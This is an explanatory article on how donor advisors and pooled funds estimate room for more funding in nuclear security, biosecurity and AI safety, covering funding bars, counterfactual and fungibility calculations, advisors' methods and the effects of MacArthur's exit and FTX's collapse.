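# How charity advisors estimate room for more funding in nuclear security, biosecurity and AI safety

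## What is room for more funding, and who estimates it in these fields?

Room for more funding is the amount of extra money that an organisation, a fund or a whole field could spend at or above a stated level of cost-effectiveness. Philanthropists trying to reduce the risk of global catastrophe use estimates of it to choose between causes and charities. In nuclear security, biosecurity and AI safety (a term that covers both AI governance and technical research), a handful of bodies publish most of these estimates. Some are donor advisors, which research giving opportunities and recommend them to philanthropists. Others are pooled funds, which combine many donors' gifts and let grantmakers decide where the money goes. Nobody can count the wars or pandemics that a grant prevented, so these bodies rely on judgement where evaluators of malaria charities can use trial data.

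The term comes from global health. A charity with an excellent programme can still be a poor place to give if the next donation would not buy more of that programme. In *The question of "room for more funding"*, the American charity evaluator GiveWell judges an additional donation by what it causes the charity to do, which can differ from the gift's official purpose.

Extra money usually does less good the more money an organisation already has, so any single figure for its room for more funding depends on a cut-off. *Room for more funding*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), calls the steepness of the cut-off a matter of definition. Dalton (2017), in *Defining returns functions and funding gaps*, distinguished two families of models that people tend to conflate: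 returns functions, which give the value of extra money at every level of funding, and funding gaps, which are single numbers. Let *v*(*x*) be the good that one more dollar does when an organisation already has *x* dollars, and suppose *v* falls as *x* rises. If a funder requires each extra dollar to do at least *b* of good, and the organisation already expects *F* dollars, its room for more funding is *x\** − *F*, where *v*(*x\**) = *b*. A lower *b* or a smaller *F* increases the room for more funding even if nothing about the organisation has changed.

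### Organisations, funds and fields

To estimate a single organisation's room for more funding, GiveWell (2019) took the total that the charity believed it could use effectively and subtracted what GiveWell projected the charity's regular donors would give. The estimate can change quickly. In late 2009 GiveWell found that VillageReach, a health charity, had room for several million dollars over six years. By early 2011 the charity had met its short-term need and had room for about $1.4 million more.

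A fund's room for more funding is the cost of the applications that meet its bar but that it cannot yet afford. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund that made small grants mostly on AI safety, gave donors an estimate of its room. Its grantmakers scored each application from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average passed a threshold. They then ranked six months of applications by score and added up the costs from the top. Funding everything above 2.5 would cost roughly $5 million over the next six months, and funding everything above 2.0 would cost $7.5 million. The fund had about $1 million in reserves and firm pledges, so its room was around $4 million with a threshold of 2.5 and $6.5 million with a threshold of 2.0.

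The boundary is harder to draw for a whole field. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of funders for nuclear risk projects, received nearly 500 applications in its first round. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the consortium awarded $5.4 million from over $68 million in promising proposals. That leaves more than $62 million unfunded, but "promising" is a looser standard than a funding bar, and some applicants may have found money elsewhere.

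Estimates at the three levels can differ. An organisation may have plenty of room for more funding by its own standard but none by a fund's. A fund may run out of good applications while important work in its field has nobody to do it. The funding gaps of individual organisations do not add up to the field's gap, because two groups may hope to hire the same researcher, or each may have asked three funds for the same money.

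### What the next dollar does

A marginal grant is the best grant a funder would make if it had slightly more money, and would not make otherwise. The Long-Term Future Fund illustrated its marginal grants with fictional but representative examples, such as $15,000 to translate a series of essays about AI into Spanish. It would probably fund that translation if it raised $5 million, but not if it raised $1 million. The fund's later *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes applications its managers had only just accepted or rejected, because they reasoned that new donations would buy work of about that quality. A donor who judges a fund by its best past grants will overestimate what an additional donation would achieve.

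Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a donation and what would have happened without it. EA Funds, the organisation that housed the Long-Term Future Fund, gives the example of a new project's first $25,000, which often determines whether a pilot runs. The same amount given to a project that another funder was about to support would change very little.

That second funder could then spend its money on something else. Fungibility is the extent to which one donor's money frees up another's in this way. GiveWell gives the example of a donor who restricts a gift to one programme. The charity moves the same sum of unrestricted money out of that programme, which ends up no bigger. Funders can offset each other in the same way. In 2023 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, was adding $2 to every $1 that others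 gave to the Long-Term Future Fund. A donor's dollar was worth $1 if Coefficient would have spent its $2 equally well elsewhere, and $3 if the $2 would otherwise have done no good. The fund left donors to choose their own figure within that range.

The funding bar is the lowest expected cost-effectiveness at which a funder will still make a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's bar was 2.9 on its own scale when it published the exercise. Funders lower their bars when money is plentiful. The 2026 essay *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that GiveWell lowered its bar that year from eight times its benchmark to six, and Coefficient lowered its bar from 2,000 times its own benchmark to 1,000. Charities just below the old bars gained room for more funding without changing anything themselves.

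Absorptive capacity is a field's ability to turn extra money into useful work, given its people and organisations. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, shows how this capacity can grow. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was a student side project. MATS could not have used a $20 million grant that year. It had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It now takes around 100 scholars at a time, several times a year.

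### Needs and gaps

A funding gap is work that money alone would make happen. It can be small or absent even when the need, meaning the work worth doing, is large. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, GiveWell concluded that the relief effort overall had no room for more funding because the Japanese government could pay for the best response possible. Haiti in 2010 was a less clear case. The need was dire, but many of the worst obstacles were logistical, and GiveWell thought too many charities might be making things worse. Smile Train, which pays for surgery, appeared to be short of surgeons rather than money.

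People who write about catastrophic risks often use "gap" for both needs and funding gaps. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists "massive gaps" that include policy work in neglected countries and projects to develop better model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. It says these gaps exist mainly because funders receive no promising applications for such work. By the definitions above, these are needs, and they become funding gaps once there is someone who could do the work and lacks only the money. Coefficient's letter describes the same sequence in its own grantmaking. Many of its best grants ended up far above its bar, but only after staff had recruited a founder and there was something to fund.

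### The estimators

Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who promise part of their proceeds to charity. The post that launched its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund described a community of over 1,700 technology founders, with more than $8 billion pledged and $800 million donated since 2015. The fund makes grants on nuclear risk, great-power conflict, AI and biosecurity. Founders Pledge's *Giving recommendations* names a project's capacity to use additional donations productively as a criterion, alongside cost-effectiveness. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* offers to fill gaps where bigger funders' capital is too slow, too politically constrained or too closely tied to particular actors. Founders Pledge also starts projects that it thinks should exist, such as a conclave on great powers and extreme risks at the US National Academy of Sciences.

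Longview Philanthropy has advised richer donors free of charge since 2018. Its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* describes tailored education, grant recommendations and reports on results for people giving over $1 million a year, who can fund the recommended organisations directly or pay into Longview's funds. Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund supports applied research, training for technical experts who might enter government, and Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues, which are semi-official and unofficial talks between experts and former officials of rival states. Its other main fund, the Frontier AI Fund, is private and for donors of over $100,000. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund raised $20 million in its first nine months, to September 2025, and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations.

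EA Funds is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism and takes donations of any size. It ran the Long-Term Future Fund from 2017 until August 2026. By then, the fund had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, has a new team and a narrower remit, and supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists a typical grant as $10,000 to $150,000.

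The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises rounds of grants, mostly on AI, and has no permanent pool of money. It runs the rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 also for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF* summarises the procedure for allocating the money, called the S-process. Evaluators rank the projects, each funder chooses which evaluators to defer to and how much, and funders who want the same project split its cost according to how much each is giving away. The 2026 main round recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest compiled by the grantmaking platform Manifund.

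Giving What We Can evaluates the funds and advisors themselves. It assesses whether each is among the most cost-effective places to give in a cause area, and allocates a pooled Risks and Resilience Fund accordingly. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) explained the decision to send half of that budget to the Longview fund, which was open to small donors. Giving What We Can's other choice was the Long-Term Future Fund. Both funds have since closed. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the organisation approached eight possible replacements in 2026 and found only one ready for evaluation, the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. It hoped to have results by December 2026 and plans further evaluations for early 2027.

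### Why Coefficient Giving's size matters

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are also Coefficient Giving's main funders, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare. Manifund's figures for AI safety, many of them best guesses from public information, give a rough idea of relative scale.

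| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million |

Longview's 2026 figure is a target from a hiring page it has since taken down. Even so, Coefficient gave more than four times as much in 2025 as the other three together. Its biosecurity grants are also growing fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts them at $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026. Nuclear security, by contrast, lost its dominant funder when the MacArthur Foundation left the field.

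When one donor supplies most of a field's income, the *F* in the subtraction is largely a forecast of what that donor will give, and the gap for other donors is whatever that donor leaves unfunded. Longview Philanthropy, for example, tells AI donors that it looks for projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund fully, that need money from a particular kind of donor (such as one from a certain country), or that would benefit from a wider mix of supporters.

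In a comment on Coefficient Giving's 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, someone who has made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million and asked why they still needed it. Coefficient replied that a group it rates highly may still want money from other sources, may have good uses for more money that fall below Coefficient's bar, may have found new uses for funding since its last grant, or may be waiting for staff to review it. A small donor has reason to treat these cases differently. Money for a group awaiting review may arrive only a few months before Coefficient's would have, whereas money for work below the bar funds something Coefficient has already judged to be worth less than its alternatives.

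The estimators are not fully independent of Coefficient either. It had supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money by 2023, and the EA Forum page *Longview Philanthropy* lists it among the funders of Longview's own operations. Moskovitz separately put up $29 million, or 46%, of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round.

### The collapse of FTX

The loss of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 showed what happens when a large funder disappears. A year earlier, the worry had been that money was growing faster than the supply of people to use it. *Is effective altruism growing?*, a 2021 analysis by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, called this a funding "overhang", and the fortune from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had made it bigger. In February 2022 FTX's philanthropic arm launched the Future Fund, which said it could in principle deploy up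 to $1 billion that year. By the middle of 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. About $30 million went to biological risks and recovery from catastrophe, and $20 million to AI. Nuclear security had no category of its own; the closest one, great-power relations, got $2 million.

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter, they said they were "devastated" about the many grants they had committed (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). According to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute, some university researchers never received the money they had been promised, and others tried to pay back grants before a court could order them to.

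All three fields lost money they had expected, though nuclear security had less directly at stake. Plans and staff had not changed since the week before, but *F* had dropped, so funding gaps widened at once. The Long-Term Future Fund's threshold was 2.0 until that November, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 after that, a rise the fund attributed to unusually many good applications and unusually few donations.

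## How do advisors work out where money is missing?

Advisors cannot observe how much good another dollar would do in nuclear security, biosecurity or AI safety, so they estimate it from past grants, the opinions of specialists, rejected applications, examples of what a fund would pay for next, and other funders' plans. Some of this evidence helps them estimate *F*, the money that an organisation or field can already expect, and some helps them estimate *v*, the value of adding to it, but few of the methods cover both.

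### Totals from grant databases

A grant database shows how much funders paid for a kind of work in the past. The usual one for nuclear security is the Peace and Security Funding Index, which lists grants with a short description of each. In Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a 2023 guide for donors, Christian Ruhl estimated philanthropic spending on the field at about $47 million a year. The MacArthur Foundation had been giving about $15 million of that, so its exit cut the total by 32%.

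A fall in spending creates a funding gap only to the extent that the lost grants were worth making. A funder with stricter standards than MacArthur's might not want to replace all $15 million. Another, with different priorities, might think that some kinds of nuclear work had been short of money all along, which was roughly Ruhl's view.

The answer also depends on how someone sorts the grants. To estimate how much money went to right-of-boom work, which deals with what happens after the first use of a nuclear weapon, Ruhl searched the grants listed under nuclear issues, read their descriptions and counted doubtful cases as well as clear ones. Such work received at most one-thirtieth of the total. But a grant towards a think tank's general costs can pay for this work even if the description doesn't mention it. Philanthropic data also leave out government spending. US Strategic Command, the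 military headquarters for American nuclear forces, studies how a nuclear war would unfold, but Ruhl could not estimate the spending on that work, partly because of secrecy.

Totals of past spending also leave out future money. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war has a 0.2% chance of starting in any year and that governments would then spend $500 billion on relief. Expected relief spending would be $1 billion a year, about twenty times what philanthropists were spending on the whole field. Relief money would arrive too late to pay for preparation, so the next dollar may still do more before a war than after one, but advisors can't determine this from a database of past spending.

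Founders Pledge measures how neglected a problem is by how well funded it is, according to its *Our methodology*. It reasons that the first funders in a field support the best projects, leaving less for later funders to achieve. But a field may also lack money because funders looked and found nothing that works. Ruhl accepts this, and counts neglect in a project's favour only if funders have stayed away for reasons unrelated to cost-effectiveness, such as a foundation board's fear of looking hawkish. Well-funded fields can also have gaps. Founders Pledge funds climate work, despite its many donors, because it thinks they overlook some of the best projects.

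### Expert interviews

Advisors interview specialists, who can explain why a line of work has no money and may know of people who would take it up. In Founders Pledge's *How we think about charity evaluation*, interviews follow a literature review that takes between two days and two months. Researchers map where the experts disagree and trace each opinion back to its evidence. Ruhl used interviews to check the one-thirtieth figure, and James Acton, co-director of the Carnegie Nuclear Policy Program, thought the true share was probably lower.

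Interviews collect informed opinion, and some of the best-informed people work for organisations that would receive the money. Nuclear specialists also have little evidence to test their opinions against. They disagree about basic questions, such as whether a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would be desirable, and more interviews won't resolve these disagreements.

Advisors save time by sharing research, but two advisors who report the same funding gap may be relying on one opinion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ruhl interviewed Acton for an analysis after Acton had reviewed an earlier version of it. Matthew Gentzel, who co-leads Longview Philanthropy's nuclear work, was one of the two outside reviewers of the finished guide. According to Giving What We Can, Longview sometimes judged an organisation's cost-effectiveness by examining other funders' evaluations.

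### Applications turned away

A fund that takes applications can count the good ones it could not afford. This method comes closest to observing a gap, because each application represents a team with a plan and a budget. The count still depends on what the fund regards as good and how widely it advertised. Founders Pledge reports that the nuclear consortium chose 12 projects from nearly 500 applications, but the low success rate alone does not show how many of the others deserved money. Applicants who expect a funder to trim their budgets may also ask for more than they need.

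Funding gaps are harder to estimate when people never apply. Ruhl describes a cycle in "right-of-boom" research, which studies how to limit the damage after nuclear weapons are used. Analysts assume that foundations will not fund this research, so they do not propose any. Foundations then find few worthwhile projects and make few grants, which confirms the analysts' assumption. An advisor who counted only rejected applications would estimate a gap near zero, however useful the research might be.

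Some funds have no applications to count. The Emerging Challenges Fund was not taking any when Longview Philanthropy and Giving What We Can's *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* introduced it under its original name. Its managers looked for projects themselves, so the number they considered reflected their own time and contacts as well as the state of the field.

### Marginal grants at different budgets

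Some funds describe what they would pay for if they had more money, as the Long-Term Future Fund did with its fictional examples. Descriptions at several budget levels give a rough picture of *v*, the value of each further dollar. Founders Pledge distinguishes four shapes that this curve can take:

- **Constant returns:** extra money buys more of the same at roughly the same price. This can hold over a limited range for a charity that hands out bednets.
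- **Diminishing returns:** the organisation has already done its best projects and moves on to weaker ones.
- **Increasing returns:** extra money makes possible something better than the existing work, such as expansion into a region where the programme is more cost-effective.
- **Zero returns:** the organisation cannot use more money at all. Founders Pledge thinks this is much more common than donors imagine, especially among famous charities.

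When an organisation's best programme is much more cost-effective than its others, Founders Pledge sometimes advises donors to restrict their gifts to that programme. But the organisation may respond by moving its unrestricted money to the weaker programmes, as in GiveWell's example.

The method's weakness is that the fund picks the examples, which are grants it has not made and may know little about yet. In November 2025, Longview Philanthropy told small donors that extra money for the Emerging Challenges Fund would go to organisations it would investigate in 2026, and pointed to its 2025 grants as a guide. The 2025 grants are better evidence about the fund's average grant than about what extra money would fund. Longview has since closed the fund, explaining in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that a public fund covering several causes needs sustained attention and that its strength lies in advising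 major donors.

### Would another funder have paid?

The remaining check concerns *F*. An excellent project may be short of money today but certain to get a grant from someone else next month. Founders Pledge's climate team asks whether another funder would have paid for the organisation, whether another organisation would have done the same work, and whether other policies would have achieved the same result. The team developed these questions for climate charities, but they apply equally to a group that advises governments on AI or pandemics. Most published discussion of funding gaps deals only with other funders.

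The effect of a possible second funder is easy to write down. Let *G* be the size of a gift and *p* the probability that another funder would otherwise have paid the same amount. Let *r* be the value of what that funder does with the money it saves, per dollar, compared with the original project. With probability 1 − *p*, the gift makes the project happen, and it is worth its full face value, *G*. With probability *p*, the project would have happened anyway, and the gift frees money that does *r* × *G* of good elsewhere. The expected value of the gift is therefore:

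*V* = *G* × [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *r*]

Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a project, there is a 60% chance that another funder would otherwise have paid, and that funder's next-best use of the money is half as valuable. The gift is then worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 of its face value, so it does as much good as $70,000 would have done with no other funder.

The second funder's next-best grant matters as much as the chance of replacement. The same gift would be worth only 0.4 of its face value if the displaced money did no good, but would keep its whole value, however high *p* was, if the other funder had an equally good project waiting. For this reason Townsend, who evaluated Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund on behalf of Giving What We Can, did not treat displacing another careful grantmaker's money as a fault in itself. Townsend thought the fund was more likely than the Long-Term Future Fund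 to displace other funders' money, but did not conclude that an extra dollar did less good there.

Both numbers are hard to know because funders rarely publish their plans and can change them when they hear that someone else has given. If *p* is between 0.3 and 0.9 and *r* is between 0.2 and 0.8, the gift could be worth between 0.28 and 0.94 of its face value. The formula also leaves out partial or delayed replacement, such as when another funder pays half the cost or pays in full a year late.

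This calculation can also leave a project unfunded when several funders make it at once. Suppose two funders each think there is a 90% chance that the other will pay, and that any money the other saves by not paying would do little good. Each then values its own grant at about 28% of its face value and waits. The project gets nothing, although a grant from either would have had its full effect.

### How Longview investigates a grant

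Longview Philanthropy uses several of these methods in a single investigation. According to Longview's *Grantmaking*, staff first choose fields where a solution would matter greatly, where they could make progress quickly and where few others are working. They then look for the parts of each field where money could achieve most. Before COVID-19, for example, they looked for projects on faster ways of producing vaccines. The research team and its network of experts draw up a longlist of projects, and staff investigate the most promising ones in two stages.

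Advisors first ask what the grant would do, which assumptions the case for it depends on, how capable the people involved are, how similar work has fared and what could go wrong. The answers make up a theory of change, the chain of steps from the grant to a lower risk. A grant for talks between American and Chinese experts might depend on the right people attending, those people learning something useful, officials listening to them afterwards, and those officials acting differently in a crisis. If any of these steps fails, most of the benefit disappears.

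Staff also ask what would happen if Longview did not recommend the grant. Townsend, who saw some of Longview's internal documents, describes two cases without naming the grantees. In the first, another funder had referred the project to Longview, and there were confidential reasons why Longview's fund was better placed to pay. Longview consulted two independent specialists and the project's previous funder, and made some of the money conditional on performance in the first year. In the second, several funders wanted to support the same organisation. Longview calculated its contribution with the explicit aim of avoiding a standoff in which every funder waits for the others. Longview redacted the calculation, so outsiders cannot check how it estimated the organisation's room for more funding.

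In the second stage, staff answer the remaining questions, settle the budget and consider what effects they would predict from the grant. Longview recommends the grant if at least two of its staff regard it as exceptional. Donors receive a written case for the grant, the best case against it and a plan for following up. Longview then checks in with the organisation regularly and investigates again before any renewal.

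Longview does not have a fixed funding bar. It ranks its current options and funds those at the top, although it also considers saving the money or passing a project on to another funder. Longview told Townsend that it makes few enough grants to compare them directly, and that keeping a numerical bar up to date would take time away from finding and assessing projects. That seems reasonable for choosing grants, but room for more funding depends on a cut-off, so a ranking without one cannot produce a total. A donor learns that a particular project is good and needs money, but very little about how many similar projects there are. Townsend also found at least one grant with hardly any discussion of its size, although an estimate of the gap ought to matter most when deciding how much to give.

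Longview added two tests for its Emerging Challenges Fund. A project needed a public explanation of its work that would appeal to many kinds of donor, and Longview considered whether the project would benefit from having a variety of funders. Some groups want many small donors to show their independence from AI companies and large foundations. A large foundation's grant is a poor substitute for those donations, so the chance that other funding would fully replace them may be low, even for a group that big funders like.

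### Founders Pledge's impact multipliers

When a problem has few usable numbers, Founders Pledge relies on what it calls impact multipliers, which are features of the problem that make one kind of grant more effective than another. Its standard example is from global health. A donor can do far more good by helping the world's poorest people than by helping people in rich countries, because the same sum matters more to someone who has little.

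To find the multipliers, advisors first look at how the problem is structured. Ruhl's main claim about nuclear war is that damage grows faster than the number of weapons used. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people. If deaths rose in proportion, 100 such bombs would kill 7 to 14 million. Ruhl cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 such weapons would kill 27 million people directly and could starve more than 250 million as smoke cooled the climate. Scientists dispute the size of the cooling, but halving the famine estimate would still leave over 100 million dead.

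Researchers then turn the structure into questions they can ask about any project. Many are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the project concerns the great powers, limits the damage from a war, is neglected by other funders, or influences how governments spend their much larger budgets. Where they can, researchers also roughly estimate the size of a feature, for example by using the number of warheads as a stand-in for the severity of a war.

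A project with several such features should be more effective than a project with one. If one feature makes a grant ten times as effective and another makes it three times as effective, a grant with both should be thirty times as effective, provided the two are independent, which they may often not be. If funders neglect a topic because it is difficult, the difficulty cancels much of the gain from neglect.

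Researchers use multipliers to decide where to look, but they have to assess separately whether an organisation can use more money. Founders Pledge's *Our approach to charity* lists room for more funding as one of six criteria for choosing among organisations that do the right kind of work. Founders Pledge spends about 20 days researching each organisation it eventually recommends.

### The 10,000-fold example

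Ruhl illustrates the idea by comparing a nuclear terrorist attack with an all-out nuclear war. Suppose the attack would kill 100,000 people and the war would kill 1 billion. The war would then kill 10,000 times as many people, so Ruhl concludes that focusing on preventing it would be 10,000 times more effective, all else equal.

A donor cannot buy the prevention of either event, only a small reduction in its probability. Let *D* be the number of deaths, *P* the yearly probability of the event and *S* the amount that people already spend on preventing it. Let *T* stand for tractability, here the percentage by which the probability falls when spending rises by 1%. One more dollar raises spending by a fraction 1/*S*, which lowers the probability by *P* × *T*/*S*. The lives that the dollar saves in expectation are then:

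*D* × *P* × *T* ÷ *S*

Ruhl's example varies *D* and holds the other three factors equal. Suppose instead, using invented figures, that the terrorist attack is ten times as likely as the war, that its probability responds ten times as strongly to spending, and that the war already attracts ten times as much money. Together, these differences would cut the war's advantage from 10,000-fold to 10-fold. If each difference were about 22-fold, the advantage would disappear.

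The real values are very uncertain. Ruhl quotes Martin Hellman's estimate that the chance of nuclear war is around 1% a year, with bounds of 0.1% and 10%, so the probability alone could change the answer by a factor of 100. Tractability is even more uncertain, since experts cannot always tell whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. The 10,000-fold difference in deaths is still a good reason to look at the largest wars first, because several other factors would have to differ greatly in the opposite direction to cancel it. It is much less useful for comparing two actual grants.

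### Why the claims are relative

Ruhl claims that multipliers help donors rank their options, but does not claim to know how many lives a nuclear grant saves per dollar. Founders Pledge's climate team explains that a ranking can be possible even when an absolute figure is not, mainly because the same unknowns often affect all the options.

Nobody knows how much crisis talks between American and Chinese officials reduce the risk of war. Estimates might differ by a factor of 1,000, so the value of any group that arranges such talks is just as uncertain. But if one group arranges twice as many equally useful meetings as another for the same money, it is twice as cost-effective, because the unknown value of the talks cancels out. This works only for uncertainties that the options share. Terrorism and all-out war have different causes and remedies, so a comparison between them depends on many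 unknowns that do not cancel.

Founders Pledge has tried absolute estimates. Its *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities* describes how researchers there used to meet to score projects in "Petrov points", named after Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. One point meant that each million dollars improved the value of the whole future by one hundred-millionth of a percent. The meetings took a lot of time, and the scores had no real basis in data. The researchers then tried giving multipliers numerical values, but found the result too uncertain and complex to rely on.

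Since then they have compared projects in pairs and scored the results with a system like the Elo ratings used to rank chess players. Their worked example compares a hypothetical group that briefs the US government on catastrophic biological risks with a hypothetical laboratory that develops vaccines. Both address extreme threats, but the briefing group wins because its work covers every pathogen and can influence government spending.

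A new project starts with 1,000 points and can gain or lose at most 32 in one comparison. Beating a highly rated project earns more points than beating a low-rated one. Founders Pledge then converts the ratings so that a lead of 200 points counts as ten times the impact, which makes a project with 1,400 points a hundred times as good as one with 1,000. The pairwise comparisons give little support for that conversion. In chess, a 200-point lead means the stronger player should score about 76% of the available points. A project that wins three comparisons out of four is probably better than its rivals, but it could be ten times better or only slightly better.

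The climate team still uses numerical multipliers but gives each one a range. A computer model draws values from these ranges thousands of times, ranks the possible sets of grants, and identifies which uncertainties, if reduced, would change the ranking. Founders Pledge's *Grantmaking methodology for high-uncertainty contexts* (2026) says the team aims to offer the tool to organisations in other cause areas.

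A donor can use a ranking to decide what to fund first, but it doesn't show how large the funding gap is. To know when to stop, the donor also needs an absolute standard (the *b* in the definition of room for more funding) and an idea of how quickly returns fall as money comes in.

### Comparing figures from different methods

In nuclear security, advisors rely mainly on database totals and interviews. The field has few large funders and a reasonably good index of their grants, and the consortium has recently added a count of applications. In biosecurity, advisors rely more on the nature of the threat and on expert judgement. Founders Pledge, for example, favours work on the most extreme pandemics and on defences that would help against any pathogen. Advisors can use such arguments to choose what kind of work to fund, but not to estimate how much more money it needs.

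AI safety has the best evidence from applications and marginal grants, thanks largely to the Long-Term Future Fund. Checking on other funders also matters most in this field, because Coefficient Giving supplies so much of the money. For larger organisations, advisors often point to missing capacity as evidence of a funding gap. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) justifies five grants partly by arguing that regulators have the authority to test advanced AI systems but lack the means to do it well. Founders Pledge and its members chose to give a little over $1 million through these grants, but nobody has used that figure to estimate the regulators' shortfall.

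A gap of "$10 million" would mean something different under each method:

| Method | What "$10 million" would mean |
|---|---|
| Grant database | Funders gave $10 million less than in an earlier period |
| Expert interviews | Specialists believe the field could use another $10 million well |
| Rejected applications | Applicants asked one fund for $10 million that it would have liked to give |
| Marginal grants | A fund could spend its next $10 million on work of the quality it describes |
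| Check on other funders | $10 million of good work would remain after other funders had paid their expected share |

Adding such figures together counts the same work several times. Suppose a think tank loses a $1 million grant when its main funder leaves the field. The loss appears in the database, the director mentions it in an interview, and two funds each turn down the think tank's application for $1 million, though they would have liked to accept it. The four figures add up to $4 million, but the work costs $1 million. If there is a 60% chance that another funder will pay for all of it, the expected shortfall is $400,000.

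Ranking fields by their funding gaps is misleading for similar reasons. The nuclear consortium left more than $62 million of promising proposals unfunded, while the Long-Term Future Fund estimated its own room for more funding at around $4 million in 2023. These figures don't show that nuclear security was about fifteen times shorter of money than AI safety, because they were calculated differently. The consortium applied a looser standard to one open call for the whole field. The fund counted six months of mostly small applications and subtracted the money it already had.

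## How large is the funding gap in nuclear security?

Most estimates of the funding gap in nuclear security start from the MacArthur Foundation's departure. MacArthur was the field's largest private funder in 2021, when it announced that it would leave after a final set of grants worth about $30 million. Analysts estimated the gap by subtracting what new funders seemed likely to add from what MacArthur had been giving each year. Their estimates range from $5 million to $20 million a year, mostly because a large promise of replacement funding fell through.

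Funders had been leaving the field for decades. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, cite Mitchel Wallerstein, a former vice president of MacArthur, who counted 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. They say MacArthur left because its board no longer thought the programme could reach its goals of halting the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating existing stocks by 2025.

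### Three baselines for one loss

The 32% fall that Founders Pledge reported is based on MacArthur's average giving from 2014 to 2020, and leaves the field with about $32 million a year. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* described MacArthur as providing roughly half the field's funding, citing two sources. The Peace and Security Funding Index for 2018 put MacArthur's share at 54% of $51.9 million, and ORS Impact put it at 45% of $81 million. ORS Impact had been MacArthur's evaluator since November 2017, according to the firm's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), so it should have known well how much MacArthur gave.

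| Baseline | MacArthur's giving | Whole field | Left without MacArthur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge, yearly average | $15 million (32%) | $47 million | $32 million |
| Peace and Security Funding Index, 2018 | $28 million (54%) | $51.9 million | $23.9 million |
| ORS Impact | $36 million (45%) | $81 million | $45 million |

According to ORS Impact's figures, MacArthur withdrew the most money from the field but also left the most funding behind. Donors will therefore rank these baselines differently depending on whether they consider how much funding was lost or how little remains.

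Part of the disagreement is about timing. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* puts the foundation's nuclear grants at roughly $100 million from 2015 to 2020, or about $17 million a year. That is close to Founders Pledge's average and suggests that the $28 million in 2018 was unusually high. If ORS Impact's $81 million covers a single year, MacArthur's part of it would be more than a third of what the foundation gave in six years. Foundations often approve several years of support at once, and an index that records the whole sum in the year of approval will show a high total that year and lower totals afterward. The safest estimate of the yearly loss is $15 million to $17 million, while "half the field" describes MacArthur at its peak.

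Definitions matter too. A question on the prediction site Manifold, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists yearly totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a searchable database of grants:

| Year | Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
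| 2021 | $27.2 million |

For 2018, the map's total is $32 million higher than the index's, or about twice MacArthur's average yearly giving. Funders may have reported more grants after the index came out, or a search of the map may also return grants only partly about nuclear weapons. ORS Impact's $81 million is close to the map's figure, so the firm may have counted just as broadly.

Annual totals after 2021 are hard to find, and the 2021 total may be too low because the question's author copied it in 2022, when some funders had probably not yet reported. Even so, the recent totals fit poorly with the standard subtraction, which leaves $32 million. Funding for the field had already fallen to $33.5 million in 2020, while MacArthur was still giving. MacArthur's final grants came to about $10 million a year. If they made up that much of the 2021 total, all other funders gave about $17 million.

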